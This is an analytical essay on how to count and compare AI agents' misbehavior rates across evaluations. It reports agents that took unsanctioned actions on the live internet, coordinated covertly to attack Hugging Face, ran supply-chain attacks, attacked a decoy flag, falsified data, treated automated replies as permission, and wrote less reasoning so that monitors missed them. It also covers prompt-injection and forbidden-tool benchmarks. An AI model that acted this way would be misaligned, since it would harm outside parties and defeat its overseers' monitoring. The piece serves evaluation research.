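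Hamilton (2026) then revisited the question with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to rise or fall as a task goes on. The result persuaded Ord that agents' risk of failure probably declines during a task rather than staying constant.

But a declining risk in pooled data doesn't show that the risk declines in any single run. Suppose half of an agent's runs carry a 2% risk of misbehavior at every step, because the tasks are full of temptations, and the other half carry a 0.2% risk. At the first step, the average risk is 1.1%. After 100 steps, only 13% of the riskier runs are still free of misbehavior, compared with 82% of the safer ones. Among the runs that remain, the average risk at the next step is 0.45%. The average has fallen by more than half, although the risk never changed in any individual run. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

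Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, can't rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a comparable two-hour task once. If the risk rises during the task, the agent is less likely to pass the two-hour task, because the risk is higher in the second hour. Zhao therefore compares how often two runs of a task both succeed with how often single runs succeed on longer tasks.

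On METR's data, this comparison suggested that the risk of failure rises within a task for five frontier models, contrary to Ord's revised view. In a later release of the data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also relies on strong assumptions, including that a long task is like a short task carried on for longer, which can't be confirmed from METR's data. And if runs launched together tend to fail together, perhaps because they share faulty infrastructure, the risk can seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao guards against this by pairing runs from different batches. So we don't yet know whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls within a task.

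A transcript shows the step at which misbehavior happened, so testers can calculate the hazard at each step, which is the share of runs that misbehave there among those that reached it without misbehaving. If the hazard is about the same at step 10 as at step 400, the constant-risk formula is adequate. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to when an agent ends an episode by making a claim. Its statistical model estimates a separate baseline for each step, along with the effects of the experimental conditions. It includes agents that make no claim within 20 steps, treating them as observed only up to that point.

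Testers should estimate the risk of misbehavior at each step separately for each task, using many runs. If they pool tasks, the risk can seem to fall in later steps because runs on tempting tasks drop out of the calculation early, once the agent has misbehaved. The risk can also seem to rise, because runs on easy tasks end early when the agent finishes, leaving mainly hard tasks in the late steps.

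### If the risk rises late in a run

If the risk per step really does rise during a run, short tests would underestimate the risk of long runs. Suppose the risk were 0.1% per step for the first 50 steps and 0.5% per step after that. A tester whose runs all stopped at 50 steps would predict misbehavior in 63% of 1,000-step runs, but it would actually occur in 99% of them.

An agent's rate of cheating might rise over a run for at least two reasons. The agent may have no occasion to cheat until its honest attempts have failed, so opportunities come late but its propensity to cheat at each one stays the same. Or repeated failure may make it more likely to cheat at each opportunity. To tell these apart, testers can compare opportunities that come at the same step but after different numbers of failed attempts. If the number of failures matters and the step number doesn't, the useful denominator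 is decision points grouped by the number of earlier failures. A developer could then make the agent stop and ask for help after, say, its third failure, which would help more than limiting the length of runs.

METR's general finding was that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when faced with hard tasks. This makes it plausible that risk rises as a task goes on, but doesn't establish it, since hard tasks could be riskier from the first step.

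### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

Agents in wide use face far more situations than any test contains, so a misbehavior that never appeared in testing may still turn up every day after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases. They start from the probability that a particular query produces a particular behavior. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, and a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for n different queries, each answered once, then:

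> P(at least one bad output) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the constant-risk formula without the assumption that every query has the same risk. The difference matters because a few queries often account for most of the risk. If one query in 10,000 produces the bad behavior half the time and the others never do, a test with 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one of the dangerous ones. A release that handles 100,000 queries would receive about ten of them and produce about five bad outputs.

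Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the worst queries instead of the average one. They estimate the probability for each query in a small test, convert the probabilities to a scale that spreads out very small values, and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that the worst result on this scale should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to forecast the worst result for a much larger number of queries.

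The experimenters tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, but also on behaviors such as power-seeking actions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. The tendency to err high is welcome because a low forecast gives a developer false confidence.

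Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that something will probably happen after release, but it is far too coarse to show that one model's propensity is half of another's. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test. Applying the method to agents would take more care because, unlike separate queries, each step of a run depends on the steps before it.

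### Counting actions or counting runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and AISI found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in the same run.

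| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of runs. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, which is higher because several runs contained more than one action. The 8.2% figure describes none of the models well. The share for Mythos 5 is about seven times that for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. That zero is weak evidence that their rate is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because at the same rate they would complete 44 runs without an unsanctioned action more than a quarter of the time.

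The ten runs were not independent, so we can't treat the nine from Mythos 5 as nine separate signs of the model's disposition. AISI says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviors, arising mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. That agent left accounts and other material online, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore be consequences of a single earlier one. If the runs had been independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With equal propensities, GPT-5.6 Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs less than 2% of the time.

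The opportunities probably also differed between runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. That agent faces a different decision from one that can see a legitimate way forward, so a fair comparison of the two models would separate the misconfigured runs from the rest. The misconfiguration doesn't explain all the out-of-scope behavior, because in some runs agents acted out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

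### When the agents talk to one another

Agents influenced one another on a much larger scale earlier that month, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then joined the attack.

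The rate of participation depends on which agents we count.

- Of all the agents that OpenAI launched, a few percent at most took part.
- Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the shared message board, 58% took part.
- Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

The last figure is closest to a rate per opportunity, because it covers agents that were present when joining became possible, whereas some of the 1,200 may have stopped running before then. But the opportunity was to join an attack that many similar agents were already carrying out and asking for help with. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the benchmark, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. We can infer little from the 90% figure about how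 often one of these agents would start such an attack alone.

Nor are 700 participants 700 independent pieces of evidence. Participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that an early stage of the attack had worked. If that agent had failed, hundreds of others might never have joined. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of N connected cases contains, where r is the correlation between any two of them:

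> effective number of cases = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Nobody has measured r for these agents. If it were 0.1, the 1,200 agents on the board would be worth about 10 independent ones, and at 0.5 they would be worth 2. A confidence interval that treats them as 1,200 separate trials would be far too narrow. The natural unit for estimating how often a large group of agents turns to an attack like this is the whole experiment, so we have a sample of one.

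Each model's share of the attackers is also not enough to rank the models. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, but those percentages might only reflect how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Ranking the models would require knowing how many agents of each had the chance to join.

### Opportunities that agents create

Dividing by opportunities works best when the environment provides them, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident created many of their own. The message board existed because one agent, after spending hours on a task that turned out to be impossible, noticed that it could leave messages where other agents would see them. The rate at which agents on the board joined the attack doesn't account for agents having built the board.

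Dividing by the number of opportunities can make a worse agent look better. Suppose agents A and B each meet 100 opportunities to misbehave during their tasks and take 5 of them. B also looks for ways around its restrictions, finds another 100 opportunities and takes 3. B has misbehaved 8 times and A 5 times, but B's rate per opportunity is 4%, while A's is 5%.

The simplest remedy is to count the opportunities that came with the task separately from the ones the agent created. Dividing all 8 of B's misbehaviors by the 100 opportunities that came with its tasks gives 8%, which puts the two agents in the right order. If the search itself broke a rule, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder, each search also counts as an attempt. Harmless exploration is harder to classify, since a good agent has to look around to do its job. Whether to correct for opportunity-seeking at all depends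 on what the rate is for.

The problem becomes harder when one agent creates an opportunity for another. In AISI's test, later agents found accounts that an earlier agent of the same model had left behind. An evaluator comparing individual runs could reasonably treat those accounts as part of the environment, but one comparing models should attribute them to the model that created them.

### Who decides that an opportunity existed

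Someone also has to decide what counted as an opportunity, usually after an incident has made one kind obvious. Before July 2026, few people would have described a shared store of software packages as a chance for agents to organize. In hindsight, every run with access to the store seems to have had that chance, including thousands in which nothing happened. Counting only the runs in which an agent noticed the chance gives a much smaller denominator and a much higher rate.

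Investigators tend to study the runs that went wrong in far more detail than the others. They find every missed warning and every opportunity to misbehave in those runs, but never learn how many of the same opportunities arose in the other runs, so the rate they calculate is too high. The rate can also be too low, if a company defines an opportunity so broadly that almost every step includes one.

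Definitions can change the numerator just as much. METR used AI agents to search transcripts for signs that an agent wanted to tamper with the record of its own actions, and found clear interest in at least 20% of them. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria and included some other ways of deceiving the scoring system. Neither figure is wrong, but if one company reported 20% and another reported 50%, the difference could come entirely from their definitions.

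Whether a count has a usable denominator can also depend on who controls the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should establish, among other things, the conditions of the incident, the safeguards in place and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The agreed scope excluded whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents, and investigating that would have provided a denominator.

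Writing down what counts as an opportunity before looking at the outcomes is more reliable. Reviewers then apply the definition to a random sample of all runs, most of them uneventful. They read each transcript only up to the decision point, so that what the agent did next can't sway them. If two reviewers working separately mark very different numbers of opportunities, the definition needs more work before the count can be used as a denominator.

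## How capability changes the count

Even if reviewers agree on every opportunity, a count of completed misbehavior still depends on how capable the agent is. If two agents are equally willing to cheat, the more capable one will notice more ways to cheat and succeed more often, which raises its count. But it will also solve more tasks honestly, make fewer mistakes that look like misconduct, and leave fewer traces, which lowers its count. It is also more likely to recognize a test, which can raise or lower the count. So we can't assume that these counts overstate how willing stronger models are to cheat.

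### Noticing more options

An agent can't take a shortcut it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found the service's secret access token, and used it to read Slack messages without the user's explicit permission. A weaker agent might have been just as willing to use the token but not known where to look.

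Two agents may misbehave at different rates because one notices the option to misbehave more often. To check, an evaluator can search both agents' written reasoning for mentions of the option, then repeat the test after pointing it out to both. If the gap closes, one agent had been missing the option.

In one of OpenAI's tests, agents with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, so how often they found the board can't explain the difference.

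A more capable agent doesn't always think of more ways to misbehave, either. On a set of very hard hacking problems, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about whether other agents were present and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra.

### Scoring attempts apart from completions

A more capable agent also completes more of what it attempts. The main remedy is to record attempts and completions separately at each opportunity. If AISI had counted only known harmful outcomes in its July incident, the total would have been zero.

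It can be hard to say when an attempt begins. For the agent that altered a shipping test, the attempt is the edit. An agent that plans to slip malicious code into someone else's software might read about the project, open an account and make some useful contributions before submitting the code. English criminal law draws the line at acts that are "more than merely preparatory", and courts still argue about which acts those are. Evaluators can avoid some of the argument by scoring several stages and publishing the share of runs that reached each one.

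Evaluators should also record why each run stopped. If a weaker agent's attacks usually end in a failed command, the agent lacked skill, but if they usually end because it decided the target was out of bounds, it behaved better. Evaluators who look only at the completion rate will count both as good behavior.

Even a perfectly measured attempt rate can depend partly on capability, because an agent that expects to fail may not try. A more capable successor might make more attempts because it is more confident of succeeding, even if it is no more willing to misbehave. Evaluators can check for this by making the misbehavior equally easy for both agents, as PropensityBench does with stand-in tools.

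### The Astra and Sol comparison

A result that AISI published in September 2026 shows why this distinction matters. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* describes simulated hacking challenges in which the agent has a specified target and everything else is out of scope. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim by corrupting software that the victim uses. According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. Other language models simulated the tools and the outside world, so the agents attacked no real victims.

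Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5's result comes from a smaller set of tests.

These are completion rates, and very different attempt rates could have produced them. The table gives three invented examples that all match the published figures after rounding.

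| | Astra attempts | Astra's attempts that succeed | Sol attempts | Sol's attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing | 36.5% | 80% | 36.5% | 17% |
| Equally able | 36.5% | 80% | 7.9% | 80% |
| Sol more willing | 32.4% | 90% | 63% | 10% |

The gap in completion rates would come entirely from skill if the two models were equally willing to attack, but if they were equally able, Astra would have attempted attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol. Each model's completion rate is only a minimum for its attempt rate, because a model can't complete more attacks than it starts.

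The evaluation collected some of the missing data. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes measuring how often models acted against out-of-scope parties, such as open-source maintainers, along with other unsanctioned behavior. But the 29.2% and 6.3% figures cover only completed attacks, and neither OpenAI's summary nor the press coverage gives the share of runs in which each model started an attack.

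Astra's advantage in skill could be large enough to explain the gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a 63% success rate on the easy tasks in one set of real-world hacking problems, 4.5 times Sol's 14%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run of AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, while Sol succeeded in none. However, breaking into a network is different from persuading a maintainer to accept bad code. In the supply-chain test, a language model played the maintainer, so success depended partly on how easily that model could be persuaded.

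There is also some evidence that the models differed in conduct. AISI wrote that Astra carried out a range of attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, including creating fake identities and posting comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. Because these steps come before an attack is completed, the higher rate may mean that Astra started attacks more often. But an agent that gets further into an attack also has more chances to take such steps, so the evidence is only suggestive, and we can't use it to estimate the size of the difference.

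OpenAI reports that Astra often asked the user before acting (81%) and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Help Net Security adds that the automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, according to the same article. Asking first seems more deferential than not asking, but it doesn't protect anyone if the agent treats an automatic reply as consent.

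The choice of scenarios could affect the count as much as skill does. AISI used the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 had most often acted out of scope. This selection is useful for studying the behavior closely, but it would bias a comparison with another model. Suppose two models each attack in 10 of 100 scenarios, with each model's ten distributed at random. If a tester keeps only the ten in which the first model attacked, that model attacks in all of them and the other in about one, although both attack equally often across the full hundred.

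OpenAI also reports from the same work that Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. This is well below 29.2%, so the two figures probably come from different scenarios or count different things. When AISI reworded the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra was no less skilled after the rewording, so the thirtyfold drop must come from how it responds to unclear limits. This result can't be used to compare Astra with Sol.

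AISI's later work suits this comparison better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which follows up the July incident, describes a similar test with five stages, from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. An agent can reach the last stage even if the delivery fails. Counting how often Astra and Sol reach each stage on the same unselected scenarios would give real attempt rates to replace the invented ones in the table.

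### Doing the task honestly

A capable agent may cheat less only because it has less reason to. An evaluator should therefore compare agents on tasks that neither can solve, or look only at runs in which the honest approach had already failed.

OpenAI did nearly this with ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string called a flag. For some of the hardest problems, the experimenters placed a second flag as a decoy in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching the decoy was about as hard as solving some of the easier problems. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

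Solving the task honestly can't explain that difference, because Astra had no honest solution in almost 99% of its runs and still left the decoy alone. Astra probably didn't lack the skill either, given its results on other hacking tasks. The remaining explanations are that Astra has a better disposition in this kind of situation or that it recognized the decoy as a trap. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target this test, although its training does penalize cheating on other tasks.

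Astra misbehaved far less than Sol on OpenAI's decoy test and far more on AISI's supply-chain test, although both tests pressured agents with hacking problems they were failing to solve. Greater skill alone can't explain both results, since it would also have helped Astra attack the decoy. The temptations differed, and Astra may well be less inclined than Sol to attack test infrastructure but more inclined to attack outsiders when the rules are vague.

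### Making fewer blunders

Some recorded misbehavior is caused by mistakes, which should become rarer as agents get better at reading instructions, even if nothing else about them changes. Evaluators can identify these cases by correcting the agent's information and checking whether the behavior stops.

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces come close to such a check. They used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions to create chances for things to go wrong. Without further guidance, Sol produced a bad outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did in 3.4%. With a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's only to 3.0%, so Sol's rate went from 5.5 times Astra's to 2.7 times.

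So at least half of Sol's bad outcomes seem to have depended on the lack of a clear rule. Perhaps Sol didn't realize that it should ask, and Astra was better at working this out for itself. But a written rule can also restrain an agent that already knew what the user would want. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters could ask each model, before it acts, whether the user would object.

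### Concealing more

If an agent gets better at hiding misbehavior, the count falls even though its conduct hasn't improved. Evaluators can detect this by giving the monitors cases of known misbehavior and measuring the share they catch. This share, called recall, has to be measured separately for each model.

The monitor's recall matters for one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence that Astra is better behaved than Sol. The company replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models, and a monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less, and occasionally this let it escape detection.

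Concealment could explain the whole difference in severe flags only if the monitor's recall for Astra were less than half its recall for Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases, it would have to catch only 42% of Astra's. This seems unlikely for the most destructive acts, which OpenAI believes a monitor can usually spot from the actions alone. The evidence is weaker for milder misbehavior, such as overstating what the agent achieved, which is also harder to identify without the agent's reasoning. Astra received mild flags on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%, so recall 30% lower for Astra than for Sol would produce that gap.

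### Recognizing the test

Recognizing a test is partly a skill, since the agent has to spot details that don't fit. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original traffic, where the work was real, the rate was 0.76%. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort.

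Recognizing a test can mask a model's misbehavior. When OpenAI left out the coding runs in which Astra or Sol mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. So the test awareness that the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't mention still could.

The same limitation applies to the system card's most dramatic result. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognized the test in half of its runs and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the other half would still be only 0.34%, about a hundredth of Sol's. Apollo nevertheless concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra was often aware of being tested and Apollo had three days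 for testing. The calculation rules out the awareness Astra expressed as the main cause of its low rate, but Apollo's caution is reasonable because nobody knows how often Astra recognized the test without saying so.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. If Astra attacked simulated maintainers because it knew they were simulated, AISI's 29.2% would overstate how often it would attack real ones. AISI calls this the main limitation of its result. In the follow-up to the July incident, AISI left Astra out of one comparison because the model was too aware of the simulation for the results to be reliable.

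However, an agent's claim that its target isn't real may be an excuse. In earlier incidents involving other companies' models, agents wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted out of scope. When AISI asked various models whether the maintainer they were attacking was real, the answers from Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained the most invalid justifications on average. An evaluator could test whether the belief matters by including strong signs of a real target in some runs and obvious signs of a fake one in others. If an agent attacks equally often in both, its belief about the simulation doesn't determine whether it attacks.

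### Scoring competence and conduct on the same items

Another approach is to give each model two scores on the same material, one for what it can do and one for how it behaves. The MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty. For each of its more than a thousand items, the experimenters first ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by having it speak for a company with something to hide. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, and counts the model as inaccurate if that belief contradicts the facts.

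Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, and many leading models of early 2025 often lied when pressed. MASK doesn't fully remove the effect of capability, because a model can lie only when it has a belief to contradict, and weaker models probably have fewer stable beliefs. Comparing models only on items where all of them hold a belief would fix this. A model that plays a spokesperson on request also may not be deceiving anyone.

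Newer models seem to have improved on at least some kinds of honesty. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a question that needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to admit this in its answer ten times as often as Astra. Saying that a tool didn't work takes hardly any skill, so the difference is unlikely to come from capability. In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into misreporting their work, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. That difference is harder to interpret, because Astra may also have had fewer failures to cover up.

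In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) did something similar for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They started with 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. For each task, they removed necessary information from the user's instructions and put it where the agent would naturally come across it, such as in a code comment. Beside it, they added a distractor, an instruction unrelated to the user's request, such as saving the operating system's kernel version to a file. A good agent uses the information and ignores the distractor.

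The experimenters ran ten models three times per task, with the same surrounding software. "Cue use" is how often a model completed a task after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions. "Distraction resistance" is how often it left the distractor alone after seeing it. The task alignment score is the product of the two.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
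|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| GLM-5 | 53% | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45% | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 57% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 61% | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

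GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed almost the same share of the original tasks, but GPT-5.5 carried out nearly three quarters of the distractors it saw, while Opus 4.7 carried out only 6%. Mavali and colleagues conclude that capability and task alignment are only weakly related. Distraction resistance is the better measure of conduct because the task alignment score also rises when a model completes more tasks.

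Carrying out a distractor is less clearly a sign of a bad disposition. In one example, the distractor was an instruction to save the version number. GPT-5.5 wrote that the task also required this, while Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the instruction because it hadn't come from the user. GPT-5.5 may have misidentified whose instructions counted. Models also resisted distractors less often when the distractors resembled the task. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of those unrelated to the task but only 50% of those tailored to it. So distraction resistance partly measures the ability to judge what is relevant, which is a different skill from finishing tasks.

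An agent can also get a good conduct score because it can't complete its tasks. Mavali and colleagues found that one defense against planted instructions cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini carried out distractors from 65% to 3%. But the defense also removed information the agent needed, so the share of tasks it completed fell from 36% to 1%. Scoring conduct alone would have made the defense look like a great success.

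The study's models are older than Sol and Astra. In the message-board test, Astra, the more capable of the two, was also much better at ignoring planted instructions. The company Gray Swan found the same pattern with prompt injection. Over 15 tries per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% reflects both the model and its safeguards.

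### Correlations across models

*AgentMisalignment* (Naik et al., 2025) tested leading models for behavior such as avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown and seeking power, and found that more capable agents tended to score as more misaligned on average. We can't tell from this correlation whether capable models have worse dispositions or are just better at misbehaving. If an agent has to discover a way around oversight before it can use it, an agent too weak to find one will score well whatever its disposition. The study also found that changing the personality described in the agent's instructions sometimes affected misalignment more than changing the model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the instructions.

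The terminal-agent study can better separate disposition from capability, because it counts only runs in which the agent saw the distractor, and carrying out a distractor usually takes little skill. Across its ten models, the correlation between tasks solved and distraction resistance is 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. Without Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation becomes −0.46, so whether more capable models appear to behave better or worse depends on that one model.

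Companies also train their models differently, which can create a correlation or hide one. The three OpenAI models in the study solved between 38% and 73% of the original tasks, but their distraction resistance stayed between 24% and 34%. The large gap in resistance was between Anthropic's model and the rest. Comparing successive models from one company is therefore more informative than pooling all the models, though a company can also change its training between versions.

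AISI's figures on cheating in its hacking tests allow such a comparison. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, with no clear trend across the three generations. Two Anthropic models had lower rates, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are more useful than completion rates because they cover what the agents did to get around the rules. But a more capable agent gets stuck less often, so the rate per run could stay flat even if the rate rose among runs in which the honest approach had failed.

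A cleaner test would vary competence within a single model, for example by changing how long it reasons before acting. Its training would stay the same, so any change in its attempt rate would have to come from the extra reasoning. But more reasoning also seems to help a model recognize tests. When Apollo raised Astra's reasoning effort from the second-highest setting to the highest, the share of samples in which it showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 41.1% to 50.6%.

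## Tests that give every model the same opportunity

Evaluators can try to remove differences in opportunity and skill before counting misbehavior, rather than correcting the count afterward. They put every model in the same situation, make the misbehavior as easy for a weak model as for a strong one, and record what each model does. Only the propensity term in the accounting identity can then vary between models, at least in that situation. Evaluators can also change one feature of the situation, such as the deadline, and see whether the rate of misbehavior changes.

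Keeping the situation the same takes some work, because online services change or go down between tests. *SchemeArena* therefore uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the output of every tool, whichever agent is being tested.

### A permitted tool and a forbidden one

*PropensityBench* (ICLR 2026) gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it, one permitted and one harmful. In one cybersecurity scenario, the harmful tool is called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". The agent's instructions describe both tools as achieving the same result, forbid the harmful one and explain the damage it would do. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of scenarios that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool.

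The harmful tool is a stand-in that the agent calls by name, with no further input, and the simulation records the choice. So a model that knows little about hacking or chemistry can make the harmful choice as easily as an expert could. This matters because the benchmark covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission), where most of the models couldn't do the harmful work unaided.

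The permitted tool takes more effort because the agent first has to collect the right inputs with other tools. A program checks that it's possible to find them all. But a weak model could still fail to collect them all and use the forbidden tool because it is simpler, so the design doesn't entirely remove the effect of capability.

Each of the benchmark's 979 scenarios has six versions, one for each kind of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The tasks use 6,648 different tools. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, wrote the scenarios, and the benchmark then tested both of these models. Scale AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, says 54 reviewers with advanced degrees checked the scenarios for realism.

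The pressure can be a deadline, financial trouble, scarce computing resources, a threat to the agent itself, an offer of more power, or a hint that nobody is watching. It builds over twelve messages. In the deadline version, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages go from automated notices to notes from executives and board members. The agent gets up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one, so at most 156 in all. The run ends early only if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

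Every correct call to the permitted tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in anything the agent did. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it gives up, the simulation sends the next pressure message and the run continues.

### Results with and without pressure

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool at any point. The last column shows the results under pressure when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

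| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
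| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

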